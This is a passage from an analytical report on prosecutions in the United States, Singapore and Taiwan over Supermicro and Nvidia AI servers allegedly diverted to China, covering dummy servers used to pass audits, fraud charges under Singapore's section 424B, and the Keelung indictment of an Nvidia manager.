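That message is not strong evidence of smuggling by itself. Honest buyers in the region had the same reason to bring their orders forward before the deadline. A supplier would also have found it harder to spot a suspicious surge that spring, when many customers wanted early delivery.

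### The compliance team's doubts

Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1 and began an audit in late 2024, according to Fortune's account of the indictment. As the purchases grew, the team also put shipments on hold. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and to weaken the reviews.

According to Nonproarchive, Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

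The leases addressed a weakness in the story. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and a B200 server draws more. If Company-1 had spent its $2.5 billion on such machines, it would have needed about 80 or 90 megawatts to run them, before cooling. Few sites in Southeast Asia had that much spare power in 2025, and a substation is harder to fake than a lease.

David Rybicki, the K&L Gates lawyer who commented on the Thai case, told Fortune (2026) in May that there were "serious compliance failures" and that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. The second claim seems a little unfair to the compliance staff. If the indictment is right, they became suspicious early enough to stop shipments, and then a board member and a regional manager got the shipments moving again. That is still a failure of the company's controls, and arguably a worse one than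 missing the scheme, because better detection would not have fixed it.

The holds also help prosecutors prove wilfulness. A sales executive can honestly believe that a customer is genuine, but an executive who helps fake leases after compliance staff have asked about capacity cannot easily claim that belief. However, the public accounts attribute the leases to Chang. A jury would need evidence that Liaw knew about them or had some other reason to know that the answers to the compliance team were false.

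Two exchanges are relevant to what Liaw knew. In March 2025, the executive in the earlier exchange sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to calm him and kept asking about GPU orders. That August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests for chip smuggling. Fortune does not identify the release, but the ALX announcement of 5 August matches the description, and ALX had bought H100s from Supermicro. Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun.

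A defence lawyer could argue that even an honest executive selling AI servers in Asia would worry about such news, for fear of losing customers to a crackdown. The messages would be much more damaging alongside others in which Liaw discussed deliveries to China. The Justice Department says the defendants' encrypted chats covered how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China they should go and how to hide this from compliance staff. It does not specify which of those messages Liaw wrote and which came from Chang or Sun.

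### The company audit of August 2025

By August 2025, prosecutors say, the servers that Supermicro wanted to check had already gone to China. The group had set up dummy servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines, in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The Justice Department says the group used "thousands" of dummies to deceive Supermicro's compliance team at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. It published photographs of some of the dummies used in the August audit.

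The audit reportedly produced a count of 2,107 servers, but the auditor was reportedly away as a guest of Company-1, the company under audit. If so, the count had little value as an independent check. It is unclear whether this was the "friendly" auditor Chang had allegedly arranged.

Even an honest count of 2,107 servers would have left most of Company-1's purchases unaccounted for. At the Earthmade price, that many servers would cost about $590 million, less than a quarter of what the company spent over the two years. If all of them had been B200 machines at around $450,000 each, the total would still have been less than two-fifths of that spending. The audit may have covered only certain orders, which would be normal, but then even a perfect result would not have shown where the other servers were.

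The number of dummy servers suggests that the diversion went beyond the $510 million, because a group that had sent only a few hundred servers to China would have had no reason to build thousands of copies. The inference is rough, since the group could have built spares or used different models.

Dummy servers are most convincing in a warehouse, where real servers sit in boxes and a copy needs only the right shape, roughly the right weight and a label. In a data centre, a server is connected to power and a network, makes noise and gives off heat, and an inspector can ask someone to switch it on or log in. Storage can be innocent, because data centres often open late and buyers may take delivery of scarce chips before they have anywhere to put them. But AI servers lose value quickly, so it is strange for a customer to keep hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them in boxes while ordering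 more.

Making thousands of copies must have taken some effort, but an empty metal case costs very little compared with a $280,000 server. The people who manufactured the cases, delivered them and stacked them in the warehouse also became witnesses, since each knew something the auditor did not. The public accounts do not identify them.

### The government check of December 2025

In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases itself. Nonproarchive calls the visit a "post-shipment verification", an end-use check after delivery. The group allegedly reused some of the dummy servers from the August audit.

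The dummies first needed new labels. Sun and another broker, whom prosecutors call "Broker-1", allegedly unboxed them and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the dummies and their boxes. Warm air softens the adhesive, so a sticker comes off intact and can be reused. They then put the dummies back into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them, reportedly on 18 December, and the Justice Department published stills with both men circled.

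Checking serial numbers against the sales records catches a buyer who has no servers to show, or who shows different servers with their own serial numbers, but not one who moves the original serial numbers onto the substitutes.

The Justice Department has not explained where the stickers came from. ServerNews wrote that the men took them from real servers, but those had supposedly left for China long before December. The group could have peeled the stickers off before shipping the servers, or taken them from the original boxes or from other dummies. Reusing stickers from other dummies would explain why units that had already been through one audit needed more work. The Commerce Department's list may have contained different numbers from Supermicro's, in which case the same dummy could stand in for one server in August and another in December.

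Sun also attended the inspection. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), he made false statements to a Commerce Department officer about servers that had already gone to China. He reportedly posed as an assistant from a law firm, which was plausible because a company might well have a lawyer present at a government inspection. The disguise let him answer questions about the dummies he had prepared.

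Nobody has publicly established whether the officer believed it. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The Justice Department more cautiously describes an "attempt to pass" the inspection. Both have an interest in their version, because Supermicro's failure looks more forgivable if the government was also fooled, and the government would prefer not to have been. If agents already suspected Company-1 by December, the officer may have recorded the lies without believing them.

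The August audit seems to have failed completely, with help from people inside Supermicro, but the December check may have either failed or supplied some of the best evidence in the case. Either way, the December check was poorly designed, because Company-1 evidently had enough warning to relabel its stock.

### How prosecutors got the footage and the messages

Nonproarchive dates the indictment to 17 March 2026, two days before the arrests. Prosecutors therefore had the messages quoted in the indictment, and knew about the hair dryer, before agents could have seized a phone from Liaw or Sun during an arrest. The public accounts do not explain how prosecutors got the messages or learned about the hair dryer.

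Investigators may have obtained the messages through a border stop, as in the Thai case, where agents read an encrypted group chat after stopping Kelly at an airport. Executives who travel between California and Taiwan cross the border often. A judge can also issue a warrant for a phone's online backup, which may be easier to read than messages in transit. Or a participant may have handed the messages over. Liaw took part in both exchanges that Fortune quotes, so a copy of his phone would account for them. But the indictment also describes chats among the brokers and Company-1's executives, and any of those people could have been the source.

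The footage came from a warehouse outside the United States, where American agents cannot execute a search warrant. The Justice Department thanked its Office of International Affairs, which handles mutual legal assistance, the formal process for asking another state to gather evidence. But the office also handles extradition, so the thanks may relate to Chang. Formal requests for evidence often take many months, and the indictment came less than three months after the recording. The warehouse's owner may have volunteered the recordings to investigators, or the local police may have shared them informally.

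What first exposed the scheme is also unknown. There are several plausible starting points:

- Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 from late 2024, and one of them could have gone to the government.
- BIS had received a tip about an attempt to move Supermicro servers through Thailand in early 2024, and agents looking into it could have come across another buyer in the region.
- A bank in New York could have reported the payments, which were very large for a company that few people had heard of.
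- Analysts could have picked Company-1 for a check because of the size of its orders, in which case the December visit may have started the criminal case.

The last of these would mean that investigators went from a first visit to an indictment in about three months, compared with 25 months between the first refused order and the charges in the Thai case. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, praised their "swift action", but three months would be a remarkably short time to find the footage, obtain encrypted messages going back to the previous spring and trace $2.5 billion in purchases. Investigators were probably already looking into Company-1, Liaw or one of the brokers before anyone used the hair dryer.

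### Sun's guilty plea

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty at a hearing before Judge Edgardo Ramos in Manhattan. On Thursday 8 October 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts. The change became public the next day through newly unsealed court documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*. Lawyers often sign a plea agreement some time before the hearing, so its date may differ from that of the plea.

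Three of the counts match the charges in the March indictment. The fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, is new. The press accounts do not explain what it concerns, and no public evidence settles the question. It could be the deception of the Commerce Department officer, but prosecutors already knew about that when they drafted the March charges and chose not to charge it as obstruction of justice. It could also be something they learned about later, such as deleted messages or an attempt to influence a witness.

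Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors. Citing Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the details of any cooperation arrangement remain undisclosed, and that the judge is expected to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027. The long wait of eleven months puts the sentencing about half a year after Liaw's trial is due to start. Sun may have agreed to testify, since that timing would suit a cooperating defendant, but this is a guess.

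If Sun testifies, he could tell the jury who ordered the dummies, what he said to the officer and how much Liaw knew. He could also explain messages whose meaning is disputed. Liaw's lawyers would point out that Sun lied to a federal officer and hopes for a lighter sentence, and jurors would have good reason to check his account against the documents.

Sun's plea establishes his own part in the conspiracy, since he admitted agreeing with others to break the export law. Press reports do not quote his account to the judge, so it is unclear whether he admitted the allegations about the hair dryer, the false identity or the full $2.5 billion.

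### Liaw's trial and Chang's absence

Liaw pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. At a hearing on 10 June, the court moved the trial to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The Tom's Hardware report and other older coverage give the previous date, 2 November 2026.

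A grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, which Liaw's lawyer disclosed in court, caused the delay. The lawyer argued that the company's response could include documents that matter to the defence. These might include emails in which compliance staff approved Company-1 after their own review, or in which other executives pressed for the sales. The documents might equally hurt Liaw's defence.

A grand jury subpoena orders its recipient to provide documents or testimony. Witnesses and victims receive them too, so receiving one does not make a company a suspect. But prosecutors may not use a grand jury mainly to prepare for the trial of people already charged. The subpoena therefore suggests that they were considering more charges or defendants. Broker-1 and the executives of Company-1 would be obvious candidates for charges, because prosecutors describe them as participants and have not publicly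 charged them. Sun's fourth count may also have resulted from this second stage.

As of October, Chang had still not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Public accounts do not give his whereabouts. If he is in Taiwan, American prosecutors have no simple way to bring him to New York, because the United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty. His absence also matters for Liaw's trial. Prosecutors say that Chang arranged the friendly auditor and helped with the leases, so he is the person best placed to say whether Liaw knew of the deception. Without his testimony, the defence can blame him for most of the deception of Supermicro and blame Sun for the deception of the government.

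### Why neither Supermicro nor Nvidia faces charges

Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In his letter, Liang calls Supermicro a victim of the three men. Liaw resigned from the board, and the company says it has cut ties with all three and is working with investigators. A separate Taiwanese indictment also names Supermicro employees.

The alleged scheme deceived Supermicro's compliance team, but it also brought the company $2.5 billion in sales. Clayton said that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Under American law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs if they mean, at least partly, to benefit the company, even when they break its rules. On the facts alleged, prosecutors could at least try to make that case against Supermicro. In deciding whether to charge a company, they also consider how senior the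 wrongdoers were, how good the compliance programme was and whether the company cooperates. Liaw's position as a founder and director counts against Supermicro.

The board's independent directors commissioned an inquiry by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the inquiry had found no evidence that management knew of the alleged smuggling or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products.

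Those findings are narrower than they look. Liaw was part of senior management until March, so the first can only refer to the other leaders, and Constantin's summary of it mentions the company's *current* senior leaders. The second would be true even if every allegation in the indictment were correct, because prosecutors describe Company-1 as a permitted buyer that passed the servers on. Private investigators also cannot force people to hand over their personal phones, where much of the alleged planning took place. The inquiry is fair evidence that Supermicro's files contain no obvious proof against its other leaders, but it cannot rule out that some of them had doubts about a customer this large and preferred not to ask.

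Six days after the unsealing, the shareholder Apurva Bhuva filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) in California against Supermicro, Liang and the finance chief, David Weigand. The plaintiffs need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, and if it survives the early stages, they can demand internal documents. The lawsuit could therefore make public the results of the August 2025 audit and the reasons for lifting the holds, even if prosecutors never charge the company.

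Nvidia's role is much less clear. It supplied the chips, but the Justice Department's announcement does not name it or accuse it of anything. In the Thai case, Nvidia's staff had tried and failed to find the end user of a $170 million order. Public accounts do not establish whether anyone at Nvidia tried to do the same for Company-1, which bought nearly fifteen times as much.

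## Singapore's fraud charges over servers

Since February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies over servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Four of the people allegedly lied to suppliers, and the fifth ran companies that allegedly bought servers obtained through such lies. None of the defendants has been accused of breaking export controls. Lying to the supplier is itself the crime in Singapore, whereas in the American cases a buyer's lie to a server maker is evidence that an illegal export was deliberate.

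Police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The officers were investigating 22 people and companies. The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming.

The public knows less about the evidence in Singapore's case than in the American cases. Singapore has no grand juries, and its prosecutors do not have to publish an agent's sworn account. Most of what is known comes from short police announcements, remarks in court and ministers' statements. None of the alleged lies to the suppliers has been published in full.

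### What started the investigation

The government attributes the investigation to an anonymous tip-off. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country and that the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He called the case "unrelated" to speculation about American export controls, but added that the servers might contain controlled items.

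Other accounts give more weight to outside pressure. Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that the case came to light after the US began investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025) says only that the raids followed media reports about intermediaries in Singapore.

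The timing explains why people connect these events. DeepSeek released its AI assistant in January 2025, and American lawmakers soon named Singapore as a possible route for its chips. Singapore's trade ministry issued a statement on the subject on 1 February, a minister answered questions in Parliament on 18 February, and the raids followed on 26 February. The news may have prompted someone who knew about the servers to write to the police, in which case both versions are partly right. That is a guess, because officials have not disclosed who sent the tip, when it arrived or what was in it.

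The tip-off remains the best-supported explanation. The ministry gave the same account in November 2026, and it would have been risky to deny that the United States had made a request when officials in Washington could confirm it. Singapore did, however, have a reason to stress its independence while American politicians were criticising it.

The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) noted that February that Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but that most of the related shipments went elsewhere. This figure mostly reflects where customers are billed. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament the same month that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. That figure may leave out the servers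 in this case, since Nvidia would have delivered the chips to wherever Dell or Supermicro had its servers built.

### Why the destination need not be proved

Tan See Leng told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. Prosecutors therefore needed a crime under Singapore law. They chose section 424B of the Penal Code, which makes it an offence to fraudulently or dishonestly make a false representation in connection with a contract for goods or services. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each charge, the same as under the US Export Control Reform Act.

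Parliament created the offence in 2019, partly in response to the LIBOR scandal, in which banks submitted false figures for a benchmark interest rate and prosecutors struggled to show who had relied on them. It took effect on 28 July 2023 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code*, 2023), less than four months before the first alleged lie about servers.

Under the older offence of cheating, prosecutors had to prove that the lie induced someone to act in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, harm. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act* (2020) explains that the new offence drops this requirement and depends instead on the intent of the person who lied. The change helps prosecutors a great deal in this case because Dell and Supermicro presumably received the full price for their servers, and a defence lawyer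 would have asked what harm they had suffered.

Prosecutors don't have to show that the supplier believed the lie. The lie also doesn't have to be material, as Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) points out, so showing that Dell would have sold the servers anyway would be no defence.

Prosecutors must prove that the statement was false, that the defendant made it or conspired with others to make it, and that the defendant acted fraudulently or dishonestly. Fraud or dishonesty is the hardest to prove, because the law does not cover honest business mistakes or ordinary contract disputes. Roughly, a person acts fraudulently if they intend to deceive someone to gain an advantage. In this case, the advantage would be access to servers that the supplier might otherwise have refused to sell.

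If a company told Dell that it would use the servers itself while planning to resell them, the statement was false wherever the servers ended up. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove where the servers went or which chips were inside. Evidence that they reached China would still help the prosecution, because it would supply a motive for the lie, and a judge might well consider it in sentencing.

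Shanmugam described the offence more loosely in March 2025, saying that fraud meant inducing someone to act as they otherwise would not have, which is closer to cheating. He also said that declarations on customs-related documents might have been inaccurate, which would make Singapore's agencies the victims. The fraud charges since then concern statements to suppliers. Singapore Customs opened a separate inquiry under customs and import-export laws, but no charges under those laws are publicly known.

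### The Aperia group

The larger of the two original cases concerns the companies Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Wei was chief executive of the group, and Jenny Lim was chief financial officer of Aperia International. Woon was Aperia International's head of sales, though early court reports described Woon as chief operating officer of an Aperia cloud company.

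Wei and Woon at first faced one charge each, over an unnamed supplier. Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that on 6 March 2025 prosecutors identified the supplier as Dell and added a charge over Supermicro. The two men had allegedly claimed that the servers would go only to the authorised recipients.

When prosecutors charged Lim on 2 April 2026, they alleged a simpler lie. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) says that the three conspired to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user. That claim should be easier to disprove, because prosecutors need only show that Aperia was not going to use the servers. The earlier wording would have required them to establish who the authorised recipients were and that somebody else got the servers.

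The case grew again in July 2026, when the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added Asus as a third supplier. The alleged conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids. Wei, Woon and Lim now face eight fraud charges each. The three companies face eight between them, because prosecutors attribute the company officers' statements to the companies they spoke for.

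### Luxuriate Your Life

Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors charged him separately from the Aperia officers and have not publicly accused him of conspiring with them. Prosecutors say he lied to Supermicro twice in November 2023, claiming first that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies, and then that he was its employee.

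The second claim shows how far section 424B reaches. Supermicro may not have cared about Li's job title. Prosecutors don't have to show that it did, but they do have to show that he lied about it for a fraudulent or dishonest purpose. A supplier might also have had a good reason to ask who owned the company, because from the middle of that month a Chinese parent would have made an American licence necessary. It is unclear whether Luxuriate Your Life had a Chinese parent.

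A smuggler could have used the lease story to explain why a little-known company wanted many servers and why other companies' names might appear in connection with them. But leasing AI servers is an ordinary business, so the story could also have been true, and prosecutors will need evidence of what Li intended at the time.

Three further charges concern how the company operated. Li allegedly took part in running it for a fraudulent purpose, helped someone get unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and helped a director of another company neglect their duties. Earlier reports said that Li had used an account at OCBC, a Singapore bank, in June 2024 to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. Together, these charges suggest that prosecutors think he moved money through a company that someone else ran on paper.

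### The first total and the present charges

At a hearing on 13 March 2025, prosecutors said the alleged fraud involved about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li, according to Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. Most reports cite the total, US$390 million. This is the value of the transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025), and not a loss to the suppliers or a profit to the accused. At the price Earthmade allegedly paid, that sum would have bought about 1,390 servers.

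That total predates the charges over Asus and most of the other fraud charges against the Aperia officers. The total may now be larger, but no updated figure is public.

| Defendant | Charges by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Alan Wei | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 1 over a bank account, 1 over a director's duties |
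| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of consenting to companies' money laundering |
| Aperia International | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering |

### Tracing the proceeds to a house

The Commercial Affairs Department, the police unit for white-collar crime, had seized 42 phones and computers by early March 2025 and was asking banks for statements. Prosecutors told the court that month that Wei was believed to have received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus. Malay Mail reported that by late June police had seized 53 devices and examined 35 of them, and that some foreign agencies had not yet replied to requests for evidence.

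The laundering charges came more than a year later. Police say Lim and Woon each received about 1.2 million Singapore dollars (S$) in their personal bank accounts, of which about S$1 million came from crime. Wei allegedly received about S$5.8 million in two accounts, including S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds.

Wei's third laundering charge involves far more money. He allegedly used about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house on Chee Hoon Avenue, which he bought between July and October 2024, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). The house is a "good class bungalow", Singapore's planning category for its largest detached houses, and police value it at about S$55 million, or US$43 million. They have issued an order preventing its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The house accounts for nearly all of the "more than $56 million" in the police headline.

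If the alleged proceeds do not overlap, they total about S$43 million, or US$33 million. That would be 13 per cent of the US$250 million that prosecutors first cited for the Aperia transactions, a high margin for an intermediary. The margin could be lower, because the current charges cover more transactions than that figure did.

In the ALX and Tampa cases, American investigators used bank records of payments from China to argue that the real customers were there. The Singapore charges instead concern money that went from the companies to their officers. Those payments can show who profited from the sales, but a large dividend does not show that anyone lied to Dell, nor does it show who paid Aperia.

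### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, 34, and two companies. Shi was a director of one, Superphi, and chief operating officer of the other, NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

Press accounts describe Shi's offence differently. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) says at one point that he consented to fraud by false representation, and elsewhere calls the charges money laundering. Tan dated the charges to 12 November and mentioned "a charge for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct" among the 41. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) gives the most precise account, in which the companies allegedly committed money laundering by acquiring the servers and Shi allegedly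 consented to this as one of their officers. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the charges in the same way, and nobody has publicly accused Shi of lying to a supplier.

Under this theory, the servers themselves are the proceeds of crime. If Aperia International obtained them by fraud, a company that bought them with reasonable grounds to believe this committed a separate offence, even if it paid full price. The offence resembles buying stolen goods, except that the supplier sold these willingly. On each charge, each company faces a fine of up to S$1 million or twice the value of the proceeds, whichever is greater, and Shi faces up to ten years in prison.

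"Reasonable grounds to believe" is easier to prove than knowledge, but prosecutors still need to show what information Shi's companies had access to. A purchase file containing Aperia's end-user statement to Dell would be strong evidence, unlike an invoice for servers. The charges also depend on the Aperia case and would probably fail if the court found that Aperia International had committed no fraud.

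The sales matter just as much to the case against Aperia. If it told suppliers it would use the servers itself and then sold 917 of them to two other companies, it was not their end user. Wei, Woon and Lim could say they had planned to keep the servers and later changed their minds. That might explain one sale, but it is much harder to believe for 41 sales in ten months. Prosecutors will still have to match the servers to particular orders, because Aperia may have bought some of them openly for resale.

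Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, valued the 917 servers at more than US$100 million. That is more than $109,000 each, far too much for ordinary office servers. At the Earthmade price, they would have cost about $258 million. This is close to the US$250 million that prosecutors gave for the Aperia transactions in 2025, although the match may be a coincidence.

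It is unclear what Superphi and NJ Global did with the servers. A finance company might buy such machines to lease them, so the name NJ Global Financial is not suspicious by itself. Shi and the companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### "Regulatory flux"

Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges against them. Their lawyers at WongPartnership said in July 2026 that their clients were cooperating so that the authorities would take "regulatory flux" into account. They described the deals as commercial transactions that involved suppliers and customers in several countries and so had to comply with several sets of rules.

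American rules on AI chips have changed a lot, but mostly outside the period covered by the charges. The 2023 chip rule took effect in the month the alleged conspiracy began, and BIS published the Diffusion Rule a month before the conspiracy allegedly ended. The rules on sales to Singapore and Malaysia were stable for most of the time in between.

A false statement about the end user would still be false if American rules changed. A buyer who finds the rules confusing can ask the supplier what "end user" means.

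The argument is stronger on the question of dishonesty. A cloud company that keeps servers in its own racks and rents out their computing power might sincerely call itself the end user, and suppliers' forms may not have covered this case clearly. Emails in which Aperia's staff asked Dell or Supermicro for guidance would support that defence, as would evidence that a supplier's salesperson had suggested the wording. But the defence would be hard to apply to servers that Aperia had already agreed to sell.

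Li's lawyers have mainly objected to the pace of the case. In March 2025 his lawyer Wendell Wong argued that police wanted to keep Li in custody for their own convenience. The judge disagreed after prosecutors warned of collusion, and Li was out on S$1 million bail by early May. His lawyers asked twice that spring and summer for the case to move to a pre-trial conference, while prosecutors asked for more time. No trial date, plea or verdict in any of the Singapore cases is publicly known.

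### What officials have said about the chips

Officials have confirmed that the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025 Shanmugam said that they "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he could not say more. Eleven days later, Devaraj reported that Shanmugam had said they "most likely" contained items under American export controls, but the ministry's transcript has only "may". Given their price, the servers probably contained AI chips, but the price does not show which ones.

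Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had left Malaysia, but that he did not want to speculate. Asked whether any chips had reached China or DeepSeek, he replied that Singapore knew only that the servers had gone to Malaysia. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. Malay Mail linked the arrests to suspected efforts to ship chips from Singapore to China, but Singapore's officials had not confirmed that link.

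Twenty months later, the official position had changed little. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) said that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. It said police had been investigating whether the servers were then sent elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, but did not say whether they had been sent on. It also complained of limited help from Supermicro and the American authorities.

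## Taiwan's case against an Nvidia manager and eight others

Taiwan's prosecutors, like Singapore's, have charged people over lies told to a supplier rather than over export controls. On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted nine people over the sale of 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. Prosecutors say that 74 reached China and that the authorities stopped the other 56. They call a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office the core figure. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), this is the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

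With eight chips each, the servers would hold 1,040 chips, far fewer than in the New York case against other people tied to Supermicro. But the B300 is more powerful than any chip in the American cases.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the fullest English account of the prosecutors' statement, which identifies the defendants only by surname. The defendant Chang is a different person from the Supermicro manager named Chang who is wanted in New York.

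| Person | Position | Alleged part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chang | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Told Nvidia that the required checks were complete |
| Lin | Sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Handled the order and agreed to share the proceeds |
| Wang | Sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Found out about the resale and took a share |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron, a Supermicro distributor | Referred the seller to a Chinese buyer |
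| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom, a data centre company | Helped conceal that the site was too small |
| Yu | Head of a customs clearance company | Individual role not publicly specified |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Supplied details of a second Chinese buyer |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger Technology, the buyer | Planned the resale and gave Supermicro a false statement |
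| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Issued false invoices to hide payments |

A second man surnamed Chen, who was in charge of Flying Tiger, is wanted but has not been indicted. Some reports count eight defendants because Ho is charged only in a related case about Albatron's money.

### How Flying Tiger got the servers

A buyer of B300 servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist, document who will use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For larger orders, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro must also inspect the site. Focus Taiwan reports that this applies to orders of more than eight servers, while 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, reports that it applies to orders of eight or more. Flying Tiger's order was far above both thresholds.

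Prosecutors have not explained how Flying Tiger got on the whitelist. According to 王, Flying Tiger took control of a company in Japan in February 2025 to act as an intermediary between Taiwan and the real customers. The group allegedly planned the exports in July, once it had a buyer.

Flying Tiger claimed it would install the servers in space rented from Chief Telecom in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for all 130. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the whole order would have needed around 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. An engineer could have compared that figure with the power available in the rented space without inspecting the servers.

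Chang allegedly emailed senior people at Nvidia that the verification was complete and asked them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to sell. The email could be strong evidence because investigators can check its specific claim against travel records, photographs and the recollections of anyone who was supposed to be there.

If an inspection did take place, Chang could say that he was deceived too. But prosecutors also allege, as 王 reported, that Chang hid Flying Tiger's lack of funds and the fact that the money was coming from a Chinese company. If he knew about the payments, he would have trouble explaining why he still believed in a Taiwanese data centre. The published accounts don't quote the documents that are supposed to prove he knew.

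### The staged audit

Reports disagree about what inspectors, if any, saw. Mills (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, says the group staged a fake data centre audit. The broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網), in *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, describes a fictitious lease and a server room made to look operational. 何 (2026), in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, adds a shell company, a counterfeit website and forged export papers.

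The two accounts closest to the prosecutors' statement do not describe a visit to a mocked-up room. Focus Taiwan describes a false claim that the checks had been done, and Lee and Blanchard's *Nine indicted over AI server exports* mentions false end-user documents and a rented facility.

If staff walked through a fake server room, the inspection was too easy to fool. If nobody went, the inspection rule was fine, but Nvidia accepted one employee's word that colleagues had followed it. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that the conspirators tried to claim that all 130 servers had already been installed. That claim sounds like a response to a later audit, whereas Chang's email came before the sale, so both failures may have happened at different times.

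Flying Tiger may have needed only a lease, a plausible room and an approving email to pass the check, if the person responsible for it was already helping the company. No public account of the Taiwan case mentions dummy servers, while the group in the New York case allegedly needed thousands of them to get past auditors.

### Three deliveries and the routes to China

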